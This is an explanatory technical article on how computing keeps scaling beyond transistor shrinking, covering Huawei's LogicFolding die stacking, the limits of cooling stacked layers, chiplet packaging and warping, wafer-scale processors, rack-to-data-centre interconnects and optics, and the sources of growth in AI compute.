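The coarsest method joins wafers that already carry complete circuits. In hybrid bonding, a machine aligns two wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them. Their insulating surfaces bond, and each copper pad expands and fuses with the pad facing it to form a vertical connection.

In a square grid, the number of connections is inversely proportional to the square of the bonding pitch, the distance from one pad to the next. The last column gives the number for a die of 121 square millimetres, the size of Huawei's new phone chip.

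| Bonding pitch | Used in | Connections per square millimetre | On the whole die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | some of the most advanced commercial logic chips | 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.5 micrometres | Huawei's 2026 phone chip | 440,000 | 54 million |
| 1 micrometre | Huawei's silicon for 2027 | 1 million | 121 million |
| 0.72 micrometres | Huawei's target within three years | 1.9 million | 233 million |

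These results agree with Tingbo He's figures of 50 million connections this year, over 100 million next year and over 200 million within three years. The last pitch matches the spacing of the wires in the top metal layer, so each wire could connect straight to a pad. With a coarser pitch, signals have to spread out sideways to reach the pads, which adds back some of the wire that stacking is meant to save.

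Only 10% to 15% of the connections in the 2026 chip carry signals, which gives one signal connection for every few thousand transistors. That is enough to split a processor core between two dies but far too few to divide every small circuit. Layers built directly on top of each other could have 10 to 100 times as many connections as bonded wafers, according to O'Boyle.

Bonding whole wafers allows more precise alignment than placing dies one by one, but the factory can't discard the bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only 64% of the stacks have two good ones. The dies also have to be the same size, even if one circuit needs less space.

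### Huawei's τ scaling law

Export controls keep Huawei from using EUV lithography. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors, prints them with older machines and several passes per layer. Huawei therefore has a stronger reason than its rivals to increase density by stacking circuits.

Tingbo He proposes to measure progress by time instead of size. The symbol τ (tau) stands for a characteristic delay, named after the product R × C that governs a wire, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* explains. The "τ scaling law" states that each generation divides this delay by a factor α:

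τ(next generation) = τ(this generation) / α

In Huawei's experience, α is about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving vehicles and up to 10 for AI systems. The delay can be that of a transistor, a circuit, a chip or a whole data centre.

This is a sensible way to get engineers at all these levels to work on one quantity, but it is a weaker law than Moore's. Outsiders could count the quantity in Moore's forecast, while α depends on the application and on which delay Huawei chooses. The clock speeds in Huawei's own plan rise from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, which is 9% a year rather than 30%. Faster clocks are only one way to cut a delay, but the rule is hard to disprove because it allows so many ways.

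The main technique, LogicFolding, divides a circuit between two bonded dies so that long horizontal wires become short vertical ones. If a square circuit is folded into two layers of half the area, each side shrinks by a factor of √2 and the wires become about 29% shorter. This is close to the 30% reduction that Huawei reports for a representative core. On some critical paths, which determine the clock speed, the reduction reached 70%. One block needed 19,000 buffers to distribute its clock signal, down from 43,600.

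Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone in September 2026 (TechNode, 2026). Tingbo He's papers call the chip Kirin 2026.

### What the density figure counts

According to Huawei, transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre in one generation, or by about 55%, which had previously taken three years of shrinking. Both numbers come from a simple formula:

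density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The teardown that 虎嗅网 summarises found a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm in the previous chip. With these values, the formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, which matches Huawei's starting value. But the formula assumes that cells fill the whole die, whereas Huawei's designs use 68% of the area. Tom's Hardware reports that, by a more usual count, the same process has 113.4 million, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's older N6. Huawei's 238 million therefore can't be compared directly with other companies' densities.

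The new figure also counts the transistors of both dies but the area of only one. Two full layers at the old density would have given 310 million transistors per square millimetre, and the stack reaches about three-quarters of that. Counting the area of both dies, density fell from 155 million to 119 million transistors per square millimetre.

The two dies measure 120.65 square millimetres each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together they total 241 square millimetres, about 1.7 times the area of the Kirin 9030's single die, which SemiAnalysis measured at roughly 140. Going by Huawei's density figures, each transistor now takes up 30% more silicon than before, and the factory also has to pay for bonding. LogicFolding fits more transistors into a phone, but each one costs more unless the second die is much cheaper.

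Huawei also cannot repeat the step from one layer to two. It projects a density of about 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2035, with three, four or more layers. Starting from 238 million in 2026, that would be a rate of doubling every 12 years.

Outside analysts also disagree with Huawei about what the chip's two dies contain. Tingbo He describes processing blocks whose logic spans both dies. But photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show one die for computing logic and another for SRAM and caches, 凤凰网 reports. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares the chip to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds a layer of cache memory to a processor.

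The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Huawei's definition of LogicFolding includes memory, and Tingbo He calls this first version "deliberately conservative", with folding only along selected critical paths. Some logic may well cross between the dies. But a die of mostly memory is much easier to stack than one of active logic because it gives off less heat.

### Where the power savings came from

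Tingbo He reports measurements comparing each block of the new chip with the same block of its flat predecessor, with both doing the same work at the same speed. The neural processing unit (NPU) runs AI models, and the digital signal processor (DSP) handles data such as sound and radio signals. Power density here is power divided by the area of the two-layer stack seen from above.

| Block | Clock and voltage | Power | Power density |
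|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | clock −63%, 0.85 V to 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| GPU | voltage −0.2 V | −58% | lower |
| CPU performance core | clock −9%, voltage −0.2 V | −41% | lower, but by less than in the NPU and GPU |
| DSP | not given | −25% | +24% |
| DSP, 2027 version | not given | −47% | lower |

The DSP is the simplest case. It used 75% of its former power on 60% of its former area, so its power per unit area rose by 25%. Folding a block shrinks its area, so power has to fall by at least the same proportion to keep the block from running hotter.

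A larger circuit accounts for much of the NPU's result. The lower clock and voltage alone would have cut its power to 0.37 × (0.55 / 0.85)², or 15% of the old value. It used 34%, so its switched capacitance must have more than doubled. Huawei had replaced one large core and two small ones with four large cores, which could do the same work at a much slower clock. The power figures also imply that the NPU's footprint grew by about a quarter, since 0.34 / 0.27 is 1.26. A flat chip with enough extra area could have saved power in the same way, so the measurement doesn't isolate the benefit of shorter wires.

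The CPU core is better evidence for folding, because it can't spread its work over more copies. If its predecessor ran at about 1 volt, the lower clock and voltage would cut the power to 0.91 × 0.8², or 58%, of its earlier level, which almost exactly matches the reported saving. Normally such a voltage cut would slow the clock by much more than 9%. Shorter wires leave more of each clock cycle for the transistors, which can then run at a lower voltage. Huawei may also have improved the core's design, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of folding.

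Huawei made all these measurements itself, and they depend on the speed it chose. At full speed, the NPU does 141% more work than its predecessor, the GPU draws 42% more frames per second and the CPU core scores 18% higher, but their power densities then exceed those of the flat chip. Tingbo He acknowledges that folding does not automatically keep the chip cool and that Huawei chose to run it that way.

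### How many layers can be cooled

Each active layer adds heat, but the surface that carries the heat away stays the same size. In a stack cooled from one side, heat from the bottom layer has to pass through every layer above it, so the power per square millimetre of footprint matters more than the power per cubic millimetre. Tingbo He argues that the heat per cubic millimetre determines how hot a transistor gets, and that a stack lowers it by spreading the power over several layers, but this is misleading for a stack cooled from one side.

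A simple model shows how many layers are possible. Let N layers each produce a power p per unit of area, and let all the heat leave through the top. The cooler has to remove N × p. Inside the stack, the boundary above the lowest layer carries the heat of one layer, the next boundary that of two, and so on. The bottom layer is then hotter than the coolant by

N × p × R + p × r × N(N − 1) / 2

where R is the thermal resistance of the cooler and r that of each boundary between layers.

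A reasonable value of R for a good liquid-cooled plate is 0.3 °C per watt per square centimetre. An r of 0.05 in the same units corresponds to 10 micrometres of wiring and insulator that conduct heat about 70 times worse than silicon. If the coolant is at 40 °C and the transistors can run at up to 100 °C, the sum can be at most 60 °C.

| Power of each layer | Layers with a good cold plate | Layers with cooling three times as good |
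|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per square centimetre | 1 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

Nvidia's B200 uses about 1,000 watts on 16 square centimetres of silicon, or roughly 60 watts per square centimetre. Two such layers would be 39 °C hotter than the coolant, and three would be 63 °C hotter, which exceeds the limit. In the model, each layer heats evenly, but real chips have hot spots. If those lie on top of each other, even two layers may be too many. Atienza and colleagues point out that warmer transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat.

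Better cooling helps less in tall stacks, because the heat crossing the inner boundaries grows with the square of the number of layers. Engineers could pump liquid through tiny channels between the layers, which would give each layer its own cooling surface. Atienza and colleagues mention a simulation tool that has modelled such stacks since 2010. But the channels push the layers apart, which makes the vertical connections longer and leaves less room for them.

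The other way to fit more layers is to run each one more slowly. When clock speed changes in proportion to voltage, power rises with about the cube of the voltage, so four layers at 63% of full voltage and speed use as much power as one layer at full speed but do 2.5 times the work. If full voltage is 0.85 volts, each of the four runs at 0.54 volts, about what Huawei's NPU uses. Eight layers would have to run at half voltage, or 0.43 volts, close to the minimum at which a transistor can switch properly. This approach therefore allows a few doublings of silicon with a smaller gain in computing, and the gain applies only to work that can run in parallel.

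Phones are an easy place to start stacking circuits. A phone can shed only a few watts in total, so the average heat flow through the stack is small, and Tingbo He says the bottom die is only a few degrees warmer than the top one. An AI accelerator produces more than ten times as much heat per square centimetre. Huawei plans to bring LogicFolding to its AI chips only around 2030.

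## Joining several dies in one package

Chipmakers can put several dies side by side in one package instead of stacking circuits, so each die keeps its own surface for cooling. This is the smallest step from denser chips to larger systems. Fast links between the dies let software use them as one chip.

In his 1965 article, Moore argued for ever larger circuits, but he added that it might turn out cheaper to "build large systems out of smaller functions", each in its own package and wired to the others. Today's designs put the parts in a shared package instead.

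### Why small dies waste less silicon

If flaws fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies of area A without any flaw is

Y = exp(−A × D)

TSMC's "5 nm" process reportedly has about 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025). At that rate, 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres are flawless, compared with 82% of dies measuring 2 square centimetres. To get 8 square centimetres of working silicon, a factory has to process 17.8 square centimetres if it makes the large dies (8 / 0.45), but only 9.8 if it makes the small ones (8 / 0.82).

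The saving depends on testing the small dies, or chiplets, before packaging them. Four untested chiplets all work with probability 0.82⁴, or 45%, the same as one large die. Testing lets the factory throw away only the bad chiplets and package the rest.

Real flaws tend to cluster, so *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) calculates yield as (1 + AD/c)^(−c), where a smaller c means more clustering. With c = 3, the yield of the large die rises from 45% to 49%, which slightly weakens the case for small ones. Chiplets also need circuits to communicate with each other. If these add 10% to the area, as Feng and Ma assume, the factory has to process about 11 square centimetres, still 38% less than for the large die.

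Packaging uses up part of this saving. Feng and Ma applied their cost model to AMD's processors and found that splitting them into chiplets saved up to half the cost of the dies. Packaging then made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core version. More elaborate packaging could cost about as much as the chips. Each type of chiplet also needs its own masks. For an 800-square-millimetre system at "5 nm", a version with two chiplets began to pay off only at about two million units.

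The yield formula treats every die with a flaw as lost, which is too pessimistic for GPUs. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 cores but needs only 132 working ones, so Nvidia can sell a die with several bad cores. Nvidia therefore has little reason to make its dies smaller. For GPUs, the main benefit of multi-die packages is getting past the reticle limit.

### Interposers, bridges and memory stacks

The UCIe Consortium (2025), which maintains an open standard for linking chiplets, distinguishes three ways to connect dies that sit side by side. The cheapest is to solder them onto the package substrate, a small circuit board. The substrate's wires are wide, so few fit between two dies.

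A silicon interposer allows much finer wiring. It is a slab of silicon that lies under all the dies and usually contains only wires. Tiny solder balls called microbumps connect the dies to it, and vertical copper connections through the slab carry power and signals to the substrate below. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

A bridge is a small piece of silicon that lies only under the edges where two dies meet. Intel's EMIB sets bridges into the substrate. Bridges use much less silicon than a full interposer, but the factory must position each one precisely. One variant of CoWoS also uses bridges, set in a larger layer of organic material.

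High-bandwidth memory (HBM) combines stacking with side-by-side placement. Several DRAM dies are stacked on a logic die, with vertical connections running through the stack, and the stack sits next to the processor. Business Wire reported that the HBM4 standard has 2,048 data connections running at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or 2 terabytes per second per stack. Dayo and colleagues put an ordinary DDR5 memory module at about 45 gigabytes per second, so one HBM4 stack can match the bandwidth of about 46 modules. Most of the difference comes from the number of data wires, since the module has only 64.

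### What it costs to leave the die

Dayo and colleagues compare four kinds of connection. A femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule.

| Connection | Spacing | Energy per bit | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring on the die | 0.028 micrometres | 5 femtojoules | 131 terabytes per second |
| Hybrid bonding | 9 micrometres | 600 femtojoules | 2.5 terabytes per second |
| Microbumps, as in HBM | 36 micrometres | 2,000 femtojoules | 1.2 terabytes per second |
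| Solder bumps to a circuit board | 730 micrometres | 10,000 femtojoules | 0.1 terabytes per second |

A grid of microbumps has about 770 connections per square millimetre, compared with two for a grid of board-level bumps. Each board-level connection therefore has to run faster, which takes more energy per bit.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads its HBM at up to 22 terabytes per second. At 2,000 femtojoules per bit, this takes about 350 watts. The same transfer over board-level connections would take nearly 1,800 watts, more than an entire B200 uses.

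The 5 femtojoule figure applies to short wires. At 0.1 picojoules per millimetre, sending a bit 20 millimetres across a large die takes 2,000 femtojoules, as much as sending it through a microbump. Splitting a chip therefore takes little extra energy for data that would have travelled far anyway, but a lot for data that could have stayed within one small block. The interface circuits also typically add about 2 nanoseconds of delay, or six cycles of a 3 GHz clock.

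Links inside a package are still much better than links between packages. In *SoC Construction Using UCIe*, Das Sharma (2023) credits them with 20 times the performance at a twentieth of the power. That is a promotional figure for the UCIe standard, and it is more favourable than the fivefold energy difference between microbumps and board-level bumps in the table.

### One bad joint can waste every die

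If each of n parts joins correctly with probability y, the whole assembly works with probability yⁿ. At 99% per part, the yield is 89% for a package with 12 parts and 74% for one with 30. Each failure can waste all the tested dies in the package. The finished interposer must then bond to the substrate, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) multiplies the yields of the two steps.

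TSMC has largely solved this problem for its current packages. It reports yields above 98% for CoWoS packages with an area of 5.5 reticles, according to Silicon Semiconductor. If such a package has 12 parts, each part joins correctly at least 99.8% of the time. At that rate, a package with 30 parts would yield about 95%. In May 2026, Focus Taiwan cited a report that EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's bridges, had a yield of about 90%.

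### From two dies to ten

Rubin's two compute dies measure around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Nvidia says the whole GPU has 336 billion transistors and 288 gigabytes of HBM4. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, but its compute dies are about the same size, so most of the increase must come from the denser process, TSMC's N3P, and the rest from Rubin's two input/output dies.

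TSMC (2026) plans much larger packages. In this table, one reticle is 858 square millimetres.

| Technology | Production | Area in reticles | Area in mm² | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | now | 5.5 | 4,700 | not given |
| CoWoS | 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20, with about 10 large compute dies |
| CoWoS | 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,000 | 24 |
| SoW-X, a system the size of a wafer | 2029 | 40 | 34,300 | up to 64 |

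The largest CoWoS package would grow by a factor of 2.5 from 2026 to 2028, doubling about every 18 months. Density grows by only a factor of 1.2 from N2 to A14.

Ten compute dies, each with as many transistors as one of Rubin's, would have 1.7 trillion in total. Doubling every two years since 1971 would give the same number in 2030. Measured by transistors per package, Moore's law could therefore continue until 2030 without any further gain in density.

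Memory capacity would grow too. At Rubin's 36 gigabytes per stack, the 2028 design's 20 stacks would hold 720 gigabytes. Dayo and colleagues wrote that terabytes of DRAM cannot fit inside a package. That is still true of the 2028 design, but a wafer-sized system with 64 stacks would hold 2.3 terabytes.

### A processor that fills the wafer

Cerebras, an American chip company, leaves the wafer as a single square of silicon instead of cutting it into separate dies, and runs wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 active cores, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026). It has 19 times as many transistors as Nvidia's B300, on about 29 times as much silicon.

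At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, Cerebras's processor has 46 flaws on average, and the chance of a flawless one is about 1 in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore designed it to work with flaws. Each core measures only 0.05 square millimetres, about a hundredth the size of an H100 core. If a core fails testing, the company switches it off, replaces it with a spare and routes signals round it.

Cerebras calculates that flaws disable 2.2 square millimetres of each of its wafers, compared with 361 on a wafer of H100-sized dies. That is 164 times as much, but still only 0.6% of the area of those dies, so the difference hardly affects the cost. Both companies also switch off many more cores than this calculation requires. Cerebras uses 93% of the cores it makes, and Nvidia 92%. Cerebras's square chip also covers only about 65% of the round wafer, whereas 65 separate dies the size of an H100 would cover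 75%.

The design's main advantage is that neighbouring cores anywhere on the wafer can communicate over on-die wires. Its main drawback is limited memory capacity. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM on the wafer, about a seventh of the capacity of Rubin's HBM, and adding more would leave less room for cores.

*DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a compromise in which researchers mounted 64 chiplets on a wafer-sized interposer. They could make each part with a suitable process and test the chiplets before mounting them, but had to solder them to a very large piece of silicon.

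### Warping

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. Solder solidifies roughly 200 °C above room temperature. As the package cools from there, the substrate tries to shrink 0.25% more than the silicon:

(15 − 2.6) × 10⁻⁶ × 200 ≈ 0.0025

A square interposer of 5.5 reticles is about 69 mm wide. At its edge, 34 mm from the centre, the mismatch is 85 micrometres. At 14 reticles, the edge is 55 mm from the centre and the mismatch is nearly 140 micrometres. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, warns that the resulting movement can exceed what ordinary connections tolerate.

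The solder holds the two materials together, so the package bends. If a plate of length L bends to a radius r, its middle rises above its edges by about L²/(8r). At the same curvature, a square package with 2.5 times the area bows 2.5 times as much, which may leave some solder joints unconnected. The DarwinWafer assembly warped significantly after soldering, and its designers attached blank pieces of silicon around its edge to resist bending. A thicker or stiffer interposer also helps. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) proposes making the interposer from glass and treats warping as a design constraint alongside area and peak temperature.

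Warping may already have changed the design of a major product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is planned for 2027. Nvidia presented it in March 2026 at its conference with four compute dies of 800 square millimetres each, according to Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026). By April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) was relaying reports that it would have only two compute dies. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributed the change to manufacturing concerns, citing SemiAnalysis.

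These reports are unofficial and may share sources, but they all cite packaging problems. Wccftech names warping and low yield, and expects Nvidia to put pairs of two-die packages on the same circuit board instead. TSMC's plan for ten compute dies in 2028 looks ambitious if four proved too difficult for 2027.

### Power and cooling

A B200 uses about 1,000 watts for two compute dies, so ten similar dies would use about 5,000. A power path that loses a tenth of the supply voltage at 1,000 watts would lose half of it at 5,000. Designers therefore have to deliver power from directly below each die, over many parallel paths. DarwinWafer does this with vertical connections through the interposer.

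The heat per square millimetre stays the same, but the cooler has to remove more heat in total. About seven litres of water have to flow through it every minute to carry away 5,000 watts if the water is to warm by no more than 10 °C. The cooler also has to touch every die evenly, which is difficult if the package is warped. The memory stacks have to stay cool too, since warm DRAM loses its charge faster.

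### Packaging capacity and cost per transistor

A shortage of packaging capacity currently limits how many multi-die chips companies can sell. C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, told investors in July 2026 that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a rival product, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and sells more of them if another company can package the dies. Monica Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in September.

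Adding dies increases the number of transistors without making each one cheaper. For a package with n identical dies,

cost per transistor = (n × die cost + packaging cost) / (n × transistors per die)

Joining more dies in one package can't bring the cost per transistor below that of each die on its own, and packaging adds to it. A company that replaces one large die with tested chiplets can save money through better yield, but it gets most of that saving only once. Feng and Ma found that going from three chiplets to five reduced the cost of flaws by less than another 10%.

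The price of packaging may also rise. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that packaging equipment now takes eight months to arrive. If packaging makes up a quarter of a product's cost, a 20% increase in its price would make each transistor 5% more expensive.

### The size of the wafer

Large interposers fit poorly on a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer holds nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles each in a three-by-three grid, which use 60% of its area. It holds only three of 14 reticles each, which use about half its area, because a two-by-two grid of four would have a diagonal of 310 mm. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, and is speeding up the work (Monica Chen, 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*).

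Panels could carry assemblies larger than a wafer, but a single piece of silicon can't be larger than its wafer. Cerebras's processor, at 54 reticle areas, is already about the largest square that fits on one. It has ten times the area of today's largest CoWoS packages. At one doubling every 18 months, packages would need 3.3 doublings, or about five years, to reach that size.

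## Joining packages into racks and data centres

Training a leading AI model takes far more arithmetic than one package can do. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A GPU that completes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would take about 30,000 years to do this many. Finishing in three months would take about 120,000 such GPUs working on the model at the same time. In an interview with Monica Chen (2026), *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics*, Nvidia's head of networking, Gilad Shainer, therefore describes the whole data centre, rather than the server, as the unit of computing.

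### One training step

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It has a series of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying by large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, which training adjusts step by step.

Take a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288 numbers per token. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes in total, nearly ten times the memory of one Rubin GPU. Suppose that 4,096 GPUs train it on 4 million tokens per step. One step then goes as follows:

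1. The system divides the tokens among 64 copies of the model, so each copy gets 62,500. This is data parallelism.
2. Each copy consists of eight groups of GPUs with 12 layers each. A group works through its layers and passes the results to the next group. This is pipeline parallelism.
3. Within a group, each of eight GPUs holds an eighth of every matrix. The GPUs calculate partial results and add them together, twice per layer. This is tensor parallelism.
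4. The last group compares the predictions with the actual next tokens. The calculation then runs backwards through the layers and yields a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
5. GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different copies add up their gradients and update their parameters. All 64 copies are now identical again, and the next step can begin.

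An all-reduce adds numbers across GPUs and returns the total to each of them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each GPU has to receive about two numbers for every number in the result.

The arithmetic for this step takes about one second if each GPU completes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, the GPUs also have to exchange the following amounts of data. The last two columns give the transfer times over the links inside a current Nvidia rack (0.9 terabytes per second in each direction) and between racks (0.1 terabytes per second).

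| Split | What the GPUs exchange | Data received per GPU | Inside a rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 64 ways | gradients, once per step | 11 GB | 0.01 s | 0.11 s |
| Layers, 8 ways | results passed to the next group | 0.3 GB | under 0.001 s | 0.003 s |
| Matrices, 8 ways | partial results, four times per layer | 130 GB | 0.14 s | 1.3 s |

If engineers split matrices between racks, communication would take longer than the arithmetic, so they keep each matrix within a rack. The other two kinds of split can run over slower links, and GPUs can do much of the communication while they calculate.

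Splitting the layers needs the least communication, but it leaves GPUs idle while they wait for the groups before them. Each copy therefore divides its tokens into m smaller portions and sends them through one after another. With s groups, the idle share of the time is

(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

When eight groups of chips process a batch in sequence, each group is idle 47% of the time if the batch is split into eight portions, and 10% if it is split into 64. Newer schedules can fill these gaps with work that no other group needs right away.

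Many recent models also divide some layers into "experts" and send each token through only one or a few of them. Different GPUs can hold different experts, but each token's data then has to travel to the right GPU and back.

### From the rack to the next site

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through switches, using a link called NVLink. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Monica Chen, 2026) gives the total NVLink bandwidth for a rack of this generation as about 130 terabytes per second. That is about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, half in each direction.

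Google connects many more chips directly, up to 9,216 in a TPU v7 pod according to its specifications. Each chip links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges also connect, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a grid of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, the farthest chip is 32 links away. Google's design suits programs that mostly exchange data between neighbours, while Nvidia's switches give all 72 GPUs in a rack equally good access to one another.

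| Level | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia rack, 72 GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight GPUs |
| Google pod, up to 9,216 TPUs | 0.6 TB/s, over six links | grows with the number of links crossed |
| Between Nvidia racks | 0.1 TB/s | about 1 microsecond per message, plus 5 nanoseconds per metre of fibre |
| Between sites 1,000 miles apart | depends on the number of fibres | 8 milliseconds |

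The delay figures for Nvidia's links come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and are for older hardware. The 8-millisecond delay follows from the speed of light in glass, about 200,000 kilometres per second, so better equipment cannot reduce it while the signal travels through ordinary fibre.

Two sites can still train one model together if each holds complete copies of it. In the example above, each site would add up its own gradients and send the other 350 gigabytes per step. At one step per second, this requires 2.8 terabits per second, or four channels of 800 gigabits. The round trip adds at most 16 milliseconds to a one-second step. Splitting matrices between the sites would be far too slow, because a single pass through 96 layers with four exchanges each would take at least three seconds in signal travel time alone.

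The size of a cluster also depends on its switches. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs connected by 144-port switches (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). If every GPU uses one port and no link is oversubscribed, two levels of these switches can connect 144² / 2 = 10,368 GPUs. Three levels can connect 144³ / 4, or about 750,000, but need five switch ports per GPU instead of three. A larger cluster therefore needs more networking equipment per GPU, and its messages pass through more switches.

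### From copper to light

Copper cables are cheap and reliable and need little power, but they lose more of a signal as its frequency rises. At 224 gigabits per second per wire pair, copper reaches less than two metres, according to 虎嗅网's *CPO技术成AI算力瓶颈突破关键，上游供应链订单排至2028年* (2026). That is long enough for connections within a rack but too short to reach the next one.

Glass fibre carries the same signal for kilometres, but converting the signal from electricity to light and back takes power. The conversion usually happens in a small module plugged into the front of the switch. A typical module for 800 gigabits per second uses about 15 watts. Replacing the copper NVLink connections in an NVL72 rack would take 18 modules per GPU, nine at the GPU and nine at the switches. For 72 GPUs that comes to 19 kilowatts, so Nvidia has kept copper inside the rack.

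Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the switch's own package. The electrical signal then travels millimetres instead of inches, loses less strength and needs no extra chips to restore it. 虎嗅网 cites industry research that puts the power saving at more than 40%. In Lambda's tests, reported by Rojas, the optical parts ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C. Throughput stayed the same, and the delay fell by 3.8% within a rack and 10.1% across a larger group of racks. Nvidia advertises up to 15 times the reliability, which Lambda should be able to check after a year or two of operation.

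The move to optics inside the package will probably take several years. If an optical part there fails, the operator can't simply unplug it. In *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, Luke James (2026) describes an interim design that puts the optics next to the package, and analysts expect it to sell until the end of the decade.

Nvidia still plans to extend its use of copper links. Its Kyber rack connects 144 GPUs in one NVLink network by plugging circuit boards straight into each other without cables, as 李 reports in *花旗Computex观察：CPO技术迎来转折点，焦点转向机架级部署*. The network needs 72 switch chips. But Nvidia also plans more than 1,000 terabytes per second per rack for its later Feynman generation, about eight times the current figure. In October 2026 the company presented a prototype with optics on the silicon interposer, according to Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype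 With Optics On Silicon Interposer*.

### Better chips or more chips?

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the data did not yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

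If transistor density doubled every two years, it would grow 1.41-fold a year. The other sources of growth would then have to supply a factor of 2.5 / 1.41 = 1.77 a year. Since the factors multiply, their shares are best compared by their logarithms:

ln 1.41 / ln 2.5 = 0.344 / 0.916 = 37%

Even at its traditional pace, Moore's law would explain little more than a third of the growth. TSMC's current pace, a doubling in about ten years, explains 8%.

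| Improvement | Growth per year | Share of 2.5-fold growth | Remaining growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 | 37% | 1.77 |
| Density, doubling every 10 years | 1.07 | 8% | 2.3 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 44% | 1.7, from more spending |
| Performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers | about 1.6 | about half | 1.6, from more chips |

The last row comes from a 2025 Epoch AI study, which the newsletter Superintelligence summarised in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold. The study covers individual large machines, not all chips sold, but its result matches the performance-per-dollar row, so an even split between better chips and more chips is a reasonable estimate.

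As a rough check, Epoch AI's sales data add up to $22 billion spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Its performance figures imply that each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing at the end of this period as at the start. Higher spending therefore accounts for 52% of the growth in computing, and better value for 48%.

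Higher spending mattered more for whole supercomputers. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Measured in doublings, spending growth thus accounts for 9/13, or about 69%, of the performance growth.

Counting chips also overstates how much they have improved, because a package counts as one chip however much silicon it contains. A Blackwell GPU can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it has two dies, so each die is only about 15% faster. When growth is measured by silicon area, larger systems account for much more of the recent increase than an even split suggests.

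The split also varies from quarter to quarter. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% to 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. About 70% of the growth in computing power came from more chips.

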